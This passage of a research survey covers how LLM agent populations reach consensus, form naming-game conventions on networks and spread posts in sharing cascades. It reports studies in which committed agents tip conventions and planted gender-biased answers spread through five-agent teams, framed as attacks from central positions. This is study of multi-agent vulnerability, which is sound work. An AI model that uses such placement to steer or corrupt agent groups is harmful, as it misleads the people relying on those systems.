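With this addition, social pressure plus bias remained the best description of the agents, whether they updated in rounds or one at a time at random times. Without it, the formula did worse on the random-time updates than simply assuming that no agent changes its opinion, because it assumed that every agent reconsidered in every round, when only about 39% did.

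When agents reconsidered at random times, even the best method's lead over predicting that nobody changes shrank from 8.7 points to 1.6 for politics and from 10.1 to 0.9 for mathematics. Agents reconsidered half as often, so there were fewer changes to predict, and predicting those few correctly adds little to plain accuracy.

The comparison shows how to adapt a prediction to the timing of updates, but not whether random timing makes communities more united, more accurate or less prone to political drift. To test this, one could start synchronous and asynchronous runs from the same answers and let the asynchronous run continue for 16 rounds, so that agents reconsider equally often in both. Concordia already offers engines for both kinds of timing, so a designer could run this test without building a new simulator.

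### How easily agents give in

Whether the update schedule matters also depends on how much disagreement it takes to change an agent's mind. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured that amount on small-world networks. They updated one randomly chosen agent per step, because synchronous updating can cause lasting oscillations and because people rarely act in unison. They prompted the agent with its previous answer and the percentages of its peers who agreed and disagreed, and asked it for a final yes or no.

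Agents tended to keep their opinions under low pressure and switch abruptly once disagreement passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority did. Agents that had said yes to a core value kept it despite opposition, but those that had said no were easily persuaded to adopt it.

Suppose ten agents can all see one another's answers, and seven say yes. If agents switch when at least 70% of the others disagree with them, the three who say no each see 78% disagreement and switch, while the seven keep their answer. The group agrees on yes whether agents update simultaneously or one at a time. If the threshold is 30%, all ten see enough disagreement to switch. When they update simultaneously, the vote alternates between 7–3 and 3–7 indefinitely. When they update one at a time, the split changes at random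 until it reaches 8–2 or 2–8. The larger side then sees too little disagreement to switch, and the other two agents join it. The update schedule therefore matters most for agents that switch easily, and a simulator that tells agents their own previous answer may make them less sensitive to the schedule.

The agents in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment and in the 32-agent communities could choose between only two answers, so neither experiment could show a gradual compromise. Ada and Ben, for example, compromised at 0.5 when they moved together and at 1/3 or 2/3 when they took turns. Such differences would be visible if agents gave their opinions as numbers.

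## The naming game: how network structure changes agreement

The naming game reduces what agents tell each other to a single word. At each step, a program picks two agents, and each chooses a word from the same short list without knowing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last few interactions, usually five, including both words and the points earned. No word is better than another, so the game isolates how a group settles on an arbitrary convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

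Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group, and their prompt doesn't mention a group. It describes a long game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the model has to pick Player 1's next word. If an agent has just met five different agents, its prompt presents their words as five moves by Player 2.

A round here means as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent takes part in two per round on average. In the larger experiments, a population counts as having agreed when more than about 98% of its recent interactions succeed.

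### When anyone can meet anyone

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game in well-mixed populations, usually of 24 agents choosing among ten letters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Populations settled on a single letter with all four models, and within about 15 rounds with all but the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

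This result isn't obvious, given the agents' habits. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched (99.4% of the time) and almost always switched after a mismatch (97.3%). If they did this without exception, the group could never agree, because two agents with different letters would swap them, as Ada and Ben swapped opinions about the bridge, and the number of agents using each letter would never change.

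Agreement therefore depends on how agents respond to longer memories, and Llama 3.1 agents responded differently to the two letters. After two mismatches in a row, an agent that had said M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had said Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries made whole groups favour M, although agents with empty memories had no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this group preference a collective bias.

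Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned the game from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would agree. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they questioned assumed it had a single partner. In a large group, players who keep repeating their first successful word would obstruct agreement, since different pairs start with different words. The objection gives some reason to doubt that the agreement is spontaneous, but general knowledge of the game can't explain why groups running on different models favour different words.

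The number of agents matters too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, such as she/he and tall/short. Some groups amplified a preference that their agents already had, some developed one that the agents lacked, and some reversed it. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". (As a statement from City St George's, the university where part of the team works, makes clear, "bias" here means a gap between individual and group choices, not a departure from human values.)

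Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that chose "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large one, so a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses determines the outcome every time. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations were an exception, as they never agreed on two of the pairs, young/old and more/less.

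### A table in place of the model

Running 10,000 agents with live model calls would be very expensive. Flint and colleagues therefore extracted a response policy from each model, which is a table with the probability of each word for every possible memory. With two words, an interaction can go four ways, because each agent may have said either word. A memory of up to five interactions therefore has

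1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible states. The researchers put each state into the prompt, recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the two words, and let the simulated agents draw their words from the table. Unlike the predicted entries in Light Society's table, these are the LLM's own probabilities, and simulations with live calls gave closely matching results.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) puts agents with these tables on networks. It uses the same eleven word pairs and the same four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (from the Qwen family). Each population had 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times, or 300 times at the largest size. The table describes their four networks for 10,000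 agents. The numbers of links are fixed, but which agents are linked is random.

| Network | Links per agent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Uneven | From 4 to 100, with a few hubs | 8.64 |
| Nearly even | At least 4, mostly 4 or 5 | 4.76 |
| Even | Exactly 4 | 4 |

In the main version, the program picks a random link at each step, and the two agents it connects play the game. Every network has the same number of interactions per round, so agents in denser networks have more partners but no more interactions on average. The network comparison in Light Society did not hold the number of interactions constant in this way.

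### How much sparse networks slow agreement

With GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ, fully connected populations agreed fastest, followed in order by those on the uneven, nearly even and even networks. Hubs may have helped agents on the uneven network agree faster, but that network also has about twice as many links as the even one. Passaro and colleagues therefore gave every agent the same number of links and varied that number.

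When each agent was linked to four random partners, QwQ populations were 1.3 to 12.2 times slower to agree than fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 links per agent, they were at most 1.8 times slower, and with 256 the difference nearly disappeared.

Llama populations didn't follow this pattern. On some word pairs, the network made no clear difference to how quickly they agreed, and on three, the order was reversed.

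People may find it harder than these agents do to agree on a name in sparse networks. Passaro and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people reached a shared name when anyone could meet anyone, but not on random networks where each person had four links. The comparison is loose because the simulated agents had up to 100,000 rounds to agree, more than any human group could play.

### When the network changes the outcome

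The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network and at every population size. These 42 exclude the two pairs on which large Llama populations failed to agree.

Both exceptions came from GPT-4o. In fully connected populations, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. On the even network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. Similarly, "tall" won at least 99.5% of fully connected runs, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the even network and 54–88% on the nearly even one. Chance matters less in larger populations, so the reversals must come from how the agents respond to their partners. Someone who tested GPT-4o only in fully connected populations would confidently predict the wrong word for the even network.

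Llama's poor results with young/old show that network structure can also determine whether agents agree at all. The table gives the share of runs that ended in agreement.

| Network | 1,000 agents | 5,000 to 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0% | 0% |
| Uneven | 7% | 0% |
| Nearly even | 100% | 100% |
| Even | 100% | 100% |

On the even network, agreement took a median of 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and only 79 with 100,000. More/less was harder. Populations agreed on it only on the even network with 1,000 agents, and only in 10% of those runs.

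In a sparse network, unlike a fully connected one, each agent has few partners and keeps the same ones. To test whether keeping the same partners matters, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, leaving each agent's number of links unchanged. With reshuffling, no population of 1,000 or more agents agreed on young/old, even on the networks where all had agreed before. Populations still agreed on African/White, a pair that had caused no trouble before, so reshuffling didn't prevent agreement on everything. Large populations therefore needed lasting ties to agree on young/old.

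Memory may explain why. An agent with four neighbours and a memory of five interactions must remember at least one neighbour twice. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, an agent almost never meets the same partner twice in five interactions. On a sparse network, an agent's memory therefore reflects what its neighbours tend to say, and neighbours can settle on a word together and pass it on. Repeated partners also fit the prompt better, because the prompt describes one partner throughout.

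Usually, though, lasting ties slow agreement down. On the uneven network, reshuffling the ties sped up agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations that reliably led to it and slowed it in three. In the ten slowest combinations, reshuffling cut the time to agreement by 45%. When ties last, neighbours who settle on a word early can hold out against the rest of the population, which delays agreement in populations that would have reached it anyway.

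### How often a hub speaks

On the uneven network, agents with many links play far more often than others. A network with *N* agents and an average of ⟨*k*⟩ links each has *N*⟨*k*⟩/2 links in total, since every link joins two agents. If an agent has *k* links, the chance that the program picks one of them is *k* divided by this total. With *N* interactions per round, the expected number of interactions after *t* rounds is

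n = 2kt / ⟨k⟩

Passaro and colleagues define hubs as agents with 36 to 100 links. Hubs average about 55 links, so a typical hub has 2 × 54.81 / 8.64 = 12.7 interactions per round. Agents with four or five links, about half the population, average 2 × 4.36 / 8.64 = 1.0 interactions per round.

Hubs' extra interactions give them only a small lead. Low-degree agents typically needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach a given success rate. To reach that rate, a hub took part in about 8.4 times as many interactions as a low-degree agent. However often a hub plays, it can't reliably match its partners' words until they have begun to agree with one another. In a few cases hubs were slower than low-degree agents at first, because they heard conflicting words from dozens of neighbours while the other agents could settle on a word with just four.

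The rule for picking pairs contributes to this difference. Passaro and colleagues also tried picking a random agent first and then one of its neighbours. Under that rule, a typical hub would have about 7.3 interactions per round and a low-degree agent about 1.5, so the hub would interact about five times as often, down from nearly 13 times.

### Committed minorities

A committed agent always says the same word, whatever it hears. Researchers use such agents to measure how firmly a convention holds. They start with a population that agrees on one word, make some agents committed to a different word, and look for the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that can make the rest switch.

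In the traditional game, where agents follow simple rules rather than use a language model, the critical mass is about 10%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). In an experiment with people, it was 25%. In the well-mixed LLM populations of Flint Ashery and colleagues, it ranged from 2% to 67%. The critical mass depends on the words as well as the model, because a word that a population tends to choose anyway is harder to displace.

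On networks, the position of the committed agents also matters. Passaro and colleagues placed them where agents had the most links, where they had the fewest, or at random. For each placement, they looked for the share of committed agents at which the population switched words in half of 200 runs. The next table gives the median share over all models and word pairs on the uneven network. The last column roughly estimates the share of all spoken words that come from committed agents, based on the average numbers of links above.

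| Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of all words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Low-degree agents | 34.9% | 18% |

Changing a convention therefore takes about one sixth as many agents at hubs as at random positions. The order was the same in every condition, though sometimes with ties. On the nearly even network, where the best-connected agents have fewer links, the medians were closer together, at 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%.

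The three placements require very different numbers of committed agents, but in each case those agents speak about a sixth of all words, as the last column shows. Hubs therefore seem to be powerful mainly because the program lets them speak so often. If so, they should be less effective under the rule that picks an agent first. Passaro and colleagues appear to have tested committed agents only with the rule that picks random links, so the 3% figure may not apply to platforms where well-connected agents are no more active than others.

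There were also large differences between words that the medians don't show. In the pair young/old, QwQ populations that had settled on one word kept it until randomly placed agents committed to the other made up about 99% of the population. In the opposite direction, about 0.3% was enough.

The next comparison places committed agents at random on all four networks. It shows the median critical masses for displacing the stronger word of each pair, which is the word that fully connected populations prefer.

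| Model | Fully connected | Uneven | Nearly even | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 21.1% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 30.7% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, tests in well-mixed populations overstate how secure conventions are on a sparse network. The same is true of QwQ's weaker words, but its stronger words show no clear trend. This is probably because committed agents on a sparse network interact repeatedly with the same few neighbours. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone has four links, about 34% of agents have at least one committed neighbour, and each such neighbour takes part in a quarter of the agent's interactions on average. In a well-mixed population, everyone meets a committed agent in 10% of their interactions. Adding committed agents to the reshuffled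 networks would test this explanation.

Llama is the clearest exception, since its stronger words were hardest to displace on the even network. In six of nine pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace its weaker word, too few for the search to distinguish one placement from another. Agreement on "her" (against "his") and on "short" (against "tall") collapsed without any committed agents. Because one of the four models departs from the pattern so often, these results are weak evidence of how a fifth would behave.

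### Biased answers in teams of five

Committed agents in the naming game push a meaningless convention. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether an agent's position in the network also matters when it passes on a biased judgement. Teams of five agents read descriptions of people and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would soon return to hospital. The agents used live calls to recent Qwen and Gemma models and exchanged answers and short reasons.

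The researchers replaced some agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, along with a stereotyped reason. They counted how many later answers differed from those in runs without the replacement. Unlike committed agents, the agents whose answers they replaced answered normally on any later turn.

In a star network, the central agent had by far the most influence. With Qwen3-8B, replacing its first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' answers and 22% of its own later ones. Replacing up to three outer agents' answers changed almost nothing, but replacing all four changed about 13.5% of the central agent's final answers. Chains were also easy to disturb, since replacing the first agent's answer changed about 25% of the second agent's answers. In fully connected teams, the average change stayed low until the researchers replaced four of the five answers, when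 it reached 12%.

This fits the finding that sparse networks are often easier to tip, but the shape of the network may not be the only cause. An agent in a chain reads one answer before forming its own view, while agents in the fully connected team first answer alone and then read four other answers. Having agents in the chain also answer alone first would show how much that first answer protects them.

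An attacker at a central position can disrupt some teams without being able to steer them towards the bias. Qwen3-8B tended to follow the bias, sometimes while explicitly rejecting reasoning based on gender. It dismissed a woman's education or investment gains as insufficient evidence of a high income, although it had accepted the same evidence before. Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed many answers in chains but mostly moved away from the bias. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of a chain's final decisions without clearly favouring either direction.

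### More words, longer memories and newer models

The extracted tables limit what the network experiment can establish. They describe how a model responds to one prompt about words and points. Testing whether responses measured outside a network carry over to one where agents exchange real messages is left to the experiments on sharing. The required format also puts the chosen word before the reason, so the models chose without writing out their reasoning first.

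All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may play the game differently. When Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned models about the rules, the more capable ones noted that the best strategy would change with many players. A current model that infers that it probably has several partners might give less weight to a single success.

The effect of network structure also depends on how much agents remember. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game with live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash, using ten letters and 16 agents with three neighbours each. They compared tightly clustered networks with more loosely knit ones. Extending agents' memory from two interactions to ten increased the time to settle from 419 interactions to 615 in loosely knit networks, but reduced it from 926 to 190 in clustered ones.

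However, groups could settle without agreeing on a single letter. In clustered networks, neighbours usually used the same letter, but several letters survived in the group as a whole. Longer memories left more letters in use on both kinds of network. Links in Passaro and colleagues' sparse networks are random, so they contain few close-knit circles. Agreement may be harder to reach on real social networks, where people's friends often know one another.

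With only two words, a population can't move from one convention to another by way of a third word. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied such indirect routes in *Indirect tipping*, using well-mixed populations with a memory of three interactions. A committed group too small to replace one word with another directly could sometimes move the population to a third word first, and from there to its target. But fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct route. Adding a third word to the list could also lower the critical mass, even if nobody promoted that word. A convention that looks secure in a two-word test may therefore be easier to overturn when agents have more choice.

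Agents can also invent words outside the game. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracks names coined by agents in about 2.6 million messages across eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name and rose with exposure to it, much as the naming game would suggest. But in open-ended settings, agents close to one another may also need the same words because they are working on the same things, so exposure may not be the only cause.

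## Sharing cascades: predicting how far a post spreads

In most models of sharing, an agent can't take back a post it has shared, so the number of sharers can only grow. This makes them simpler than the naming game, in which an agent can go back to a word it has dropped. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to predict the final number of sharers from the behaviour of a single agent. They measured how likely an agent is to share a post when some of its contacts have, calculated how far the post should spread, and compared the result with full simulations of 1,000 LLM agents.

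### A number of contacts or a fraction of them

Suppose Ada follows 10 accounts and Ben follows 100. Two of the accounts Ada follows have shared a post, and so have 20 of the accounts Ben follows. If agents respond to the fraction of accounts that have shared the post, Ada and Ben are equally likely to pass it on, but if they respond to the number, Ben is much more likely to.

In a threshold model, an agent acts once enough of its contacts have acted. Mark Granovetter expressed the threshold as a number of people in 1978. Watts (2002) used a fraction in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, reasoning that each signal matters less to someone who receives many. Centola and Macy (2007) argue in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that the choice depends on whether people who haven't acted have any influence. A fraction seems right for littering, because people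 may notice both the neighbours who litter and those who don't. A number seems right for an urban legend, which may become credible once enough people have told it, however many have never mentioned it.

If agents adopt a behaviour once 1 of their 8 contacts has, a single link can carry it to a new part of the network. If they need 6 of 48 contacts, the threshold is still 12.5%, but six links have to lead to the same agent. Centola and Macy call a behaviour that needs two or more sources a complex contagion.

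If the threshold is 18%, an agent with five contacts acts as soon as one of them does (20%), but an agent with six doesn't (17%). Watts showed that a very small group of first movers can set off a large cascade only if the agents that need only one source form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. Adding links connects these agents to one another, but it also leaves fewer of them, because each contact becomes a smaller fraction of an agent's total. Such cascades therefore occur only on networks that are neither too sparse nor too dense.

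### A thousand agents and four posts

Baumann and Starnini's agents all run on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, shows it one post, and adds that *m* of the *k* peers it follows support the post. The model must answer yes or no to resharing the post. The four posts, each one sentence long, state that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

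Of the three kinds of network, two are random, with averages of two and five contacts per agent. The third is a Barabási–Albert network with an average of almost six. Most of its agents have three to five contacts, but a few hubs have far more, up to 155.

At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called seeds, have already shared the post. In each synchronous round, the program calls the model for every agent that hasn't shared the post and has a contact who has shared it since the agent's last decision. An agent that declines decides again when another contact shares, but its prompt doesn't mention that it declined earlier. The cascade ends after a round without new sharers. Unlike OASIS, this simulation has no feed, so agents can't miss a contact's post and no other posts compete with it.

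### How one agent responds

To measure the response, Baumann and Starnini tested 147 degrees (numbers of contacts) between 1 and 155. At each degree, they gave the model the same prompt 200 times for every possible number of contacts who had shared the post. This took about two million calls per post and produced a table of *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent answers yes when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared.

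Neither kind of threshold fits this table. With two sharers out of 10, as in Ada's case, an agent almost never shares (at most 1% of the time). With 20 out of 100, as in Ben's, it shares between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction alone therefore can't explain the response. Nor can the number alone, since agents with more contacts need more sharers before they are likelier than not to join them:

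| Accounts followed | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The ranges cover the four posts. The wording of a post affects agents with few contacts the most. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared a post, the agent also shares it 82% of the time if it is the gun post, but at most 23% of the time for any of the other three.

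It isn't clear that people respond in this way. According to Baumann and Starnini, *Local cascades induced global contagion* (Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2016) found that the fraction of contacts who had to adopt a service before a Skype user would didn't appear to depend on how many contacts the user had. Studies of Twitter found that well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention. The LLM agents with more contacts are also less responsive to a given number of sharers, but competition can't be the reason, because they see only one post.

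### A new chance with every sharer

An agent that ends the cascade with several sharing contacts has had several chances to say yes. Suppose Ben follows only three accounts, and one of them shares the post about the police. He passes it on with probability 0.23. If the probability were still 0.23 when a second contact shared, he would refuse both times with probability 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59, so the chance that he shares at some point would be 0.41. In general,

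F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Baumann and Starnini call *F* the effective response. Even small probabilities can matter when repeated. An agent that said yes 5% of the time would have a 64% probability of sharing at least once in 20 chances.

The multiplication is correct only because the agents have no memory. A person who has twice decided against sharing a post has probably made up their mind, and an LLM agent that could read its own earlier refusals might stick to them too. In that case *F* would be too high, especially for hubs, which get the most chances to share.

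*F* depends on how many contacts have shared, not on the order in which they did so. We can therefore treat each agent as drawing a threshold at the start and sharing once that many contacts have shared. Synchronous rounds and one-at-a-time updating then produce the same range of final cascades, though by different paths. The choice of clock did change the outcome when Ada and Ben kept swapping opinions about the bridge. For cascades, the result holds only if sharing is permanent and an agent whose number of sharing contacts jumps from zero to three in one round considers one, two and three sharers in turn. If the agent considered only three, it would get fewer chances to share under synchronous updating, and the clock would affect how far posts spread.

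### From one agent to the whole network

Mean-field theory replaces the detailed network with averages. Baumann and Starnini use a version from Gleeson and Cahalane's *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007).

For example, suppose that everyone in a very large random network has five contacts and shares a post once two of them have. Ada hasn't shared yet, and *q* is the probability that Ben, one of her contacts, has. Unless Ben is a seed, he needs at least two sharers among his other four contacts, since Ada can't have influenced him. Gleeson and Porter (2017), in *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions*, show that a cruder theory, which counts all five contacts, doesn't match simulations. It ignores the direction of spread, so Ada and Ben can each help cause the other to share.

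If 5% of agents are seeds, *q* starts at 5%. The chance that at least two of Ben's other four contacts have shared is then 1.4%, which raises *q* to 6.3%. Repeating the calculation with this value gives 7.1%, and the increases shrink until *q* settles just below 10%. In the end, about 12% of agents share the post. If 5.2% are seeds, the increases shrink for a while and then grow again, until everyone has shared. The tipping point is at about 5.1% seeds.

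For a real network, the calculation has to average over agents with different degrees:

q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ wₖ Σₘ B(m; k − 1, q) F(m, k)

Here *s* is the fraction of seeds, and *B*(*m*; *n*, *q*) is the binomial probability that exactly *m* of *n* contacts have shared if each has done so with probability *q*. The weight *w*ₖ is the chance that a random link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. It equals *k**p*ₖ/⟨*k*⟩, where *p*ₖ is the fraction of agents with *k* contacts and ⟨*k*⟩ is the average degree. Hubs count for more in *w*ₖ than in *p*ₖ because more links lead to them. Once *q* has settled, the final size of the cascade follows from

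final share = s + (1 − s) Σₖ pₖ Σₘ B(m; k, q) F(m, k)

This time all *k* contacts count, because the formula asks whether an agent ends up sharing, whoever its contacts are.

The theory also provides a quick test of whether a handful of seeds can be enough. When nearly nobody has shared, an agent will see at most one sharing contact, so the average number of new sharers that each sharer creates is

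R = Σₖ wₖ (k − 1) F(1, k)

If *R* is above 1, even a few seeds can set off a large cascade. On the sparse random network, *R* is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. A chain that starts with one sharer therefore reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.79) = 4.8 agents for the gun post, including the first, and at most 1.5 for the others. With enough seeds, the longer chains start to meet, and agents that didn't share the post after encountering one sharer encounter a second.

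The next table shows the predicted percentage of seeds at which half of all agents end up sharing. The first column of figures gives the measured response when one of three contacts has shared.

| Post | Response to 1 of 3 | Random, average 2 | Random, average 5 | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Defund the police | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
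| Limit migration | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | 2% | More than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The gun post needs the fewest seeds on the sparsest network, where most agents have so few contacts that a single sharer often persuades them. The other three posts need the most seeds there, because they depend on agents seeing several sharers.

In the full simulations with live model calls, the required percentage of seeds ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network, almost exactly as predicted. On the network with hubs, it ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly above the prediction. Baumann and Starnini attribute such gaps near the tipping point to the networks' small size, since the theory assumes an infinite network.

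### Why an average response fails

Measuring the response at every degree takes a lot of computation, because the number of cases grows with the square of the largest degree. Using one curve for every agent would take less. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging the measured curves, giving equal weight to each degree that occurs in the network. The averaged curve gives the probability that an agent shares a post based on the fraction of its contacts who have shared it, regardless of the agent's degree.

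The averaged curve gives badly wrong predictions on the network with hubs. Only 11% of the agents have ten or more contacts, but because their numbers of contacts vary so much, they account for 94% of the average. The average agent therefore behaves almost like a hub. For the post about limiting migration, it is more likely than not to share once 20% of its contacts have shared, whereas agents with three to five contacts need 37–46%. The averaged curve predicts that a seed share of 1% or less is enough for any of the four posts to spread through the network, but the true figure is between 4% and 13%.

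The averaged curve can also underestimate how far a post spreads. On the sparse network, it gives an agent a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when a third of its contacts have shared it, but the measured chance is 82% for an agent with one sharer among three contacts. Because the curve sets these agents' chance of sharing too low, it misses a cascade that reaches most of the network and underestimates the final size by up to 50 percentage points.

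However, these failures are partly due to a poor averaging method, which counts each degree once. Weighting each degree by how many agents have it cuts the typical error in the final size from 14.0 to 9.0 percentage points, and weighting by how many links lead to those agents cuts it to 7.6. Both weightings are still clearly worse than the full table, and each makes the prediction worse in three of the 12 combinations of post and network.

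A response measured in one large group is a worse substitute. Baumann and Starnini made every agent respond like an agent with 155 contacts. When the response depended on the fraction of an agent's contacts who shared a post, every post spread through every network, even from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5%. When it depended on the number of contacts who shared, posts hardly spread beyond the seeds, because most agents have fewer contacts than the number needed to get an agent with 155 contacts to share.

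To isolate the effect of unequal degrees, the researchers started with a network where every agent had seven contacts, then gradually moved links from poorly connected agents to well-connected ones, keeping the average at seven. At first the averaged curve was exact, since there was only one degree to average. By the end, its error for the four posts had grown to between 17 and 30 percentage points. When the researchers weighted each degree by its number of agents, the error grew less consistently, in 11 of 16 tests.

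A fixed correction factor can't repair the average. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is

error = Σₘ Σₖ W(m, k) × [F(m, k) − F̄(m, k)]

where *F̄* is the effective response based on the averaged curve. The weight *W* is never negative, and it is largest for the combinations of *m* and *k* that agents actually encounter during the cascade. If the average is too willing to share in those cases, it overestimates the cascade, and if it is too cautious, it underestimates it. Which of these happens depends on the post as well as the network. On the denser random network, the average was off by nearly the same overall amount for three of the posts, but the errors in the final size were 3.7, 7.3 and 11.3 points.

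*W* also grows near the tipping point, where one extra sharer sets off a long chain of others. If each extra sharer leads to 0.5 more, the total effect is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 times the original, and if each leads to 0.9 more, it is ten times the original. Small mistakes in the measured response therefore matter most when predicting whether a post will tip.

### How much the agreement shows

The full table is almost certain to agree closely with the simulations, because each agent sees only the post, *m* and *k*, has no memory, and receives the same prompt that the researchers used for the measurement. Drawing an agent's answer from the table is therefore the same as calling the model, apart from sampling error. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge this, and present the failure of the averaged curves as the more informative result. The comparison also uses no human data, so unlike the OASIS test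 on 198 real cascades, it can't show whether posts spread among these agents as they do among people.

Two posts spread slightly more easily among the LLM agents than the table predicted: the one about the police and, to a lesser extent, the one about limiting migration. For the police post, the averaged curve was even closer to the simulation than the table's prediction on both random networks. The measurement and the simulation used the same prompts, so differences in what the agents saw can't explain these gaps. Errors in the estimated probabilities may have caused them, since each estimate comes from only 200 answers.

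The dependence on degree may be largely due to the prompt, which gives both numbers ("20 out of 100"). A real platform might show only that 20 contacts have shared a post. An agent given only that number wouldn't know its degree, so it couldn't respond to it. Baumann and Starnini suggest comparing such displays, which would be easy to do. They tested one small model with one prompt and didn't reword the posts, so the unusual response to the gun post may depend on its exact phrasing. A stronger model might also treat 2 out of 10 and 20 out of 100 more alike.

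These results also bear on the naming game, where Passaro and colleagues applied responses measured with a two-player prompt to networks. This was safe in their simulation because an agent's prompt contains only its recent interactions, never its number of contacts. It would not be safe if agents could see how many contacts they have or how many of those contacts use each word. The sharing experiment also does not show that responses carry over to agents who exchange arguments, since its agents only read a count.

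Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, estimated the probability that an agent adopts a claim, given how many peers endorse it. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply, which is typical of complex contagion. The number of endorsements needed depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source was, and the agent's own disposition. Banerjee and Moghaddas could largely combine these three influences into one, which they interpret as how well the claim fits what the agent already believes. If this holds for other models, researchers may be able to predict the spread of a new claim without repeating millions of model calls for each one.

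### When contacts know one another

The mean-field calculation assumes that Ben's other contacts don't know Ada or one another. In real social networks they often do, and these ties change how complex contagions spread.

Centola and Macy illustrate this with a ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side. If an agent adopts a behaviour only after two of its contacts have, the behaviour can still travel around the ring, because neighbouring agents share many contacts and can reinforce one another. A single long link to the far side would speed up news that people pass on at first hearing, but it would not help this behaviour spread, because the agent at the other end would still have only one source. A useful shortcut needs three links, two to one agent on the far side and a third to that agent's neighbour, which then also has two active contacts. Replacing local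 links with random ones may also remove the shared contacts that provide reinforcement, so a network can become too random for a complex contagion to spread at all.

LLM agents seem to behave the same way. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that beliefs spread further on clustered networks, where contacts tend to know one another, than on random ones, and that agreement was much harder to remove than to establish because agents that share a belief keep reinforcing it. A model in which sharing is permanent can't reproduce this difference.

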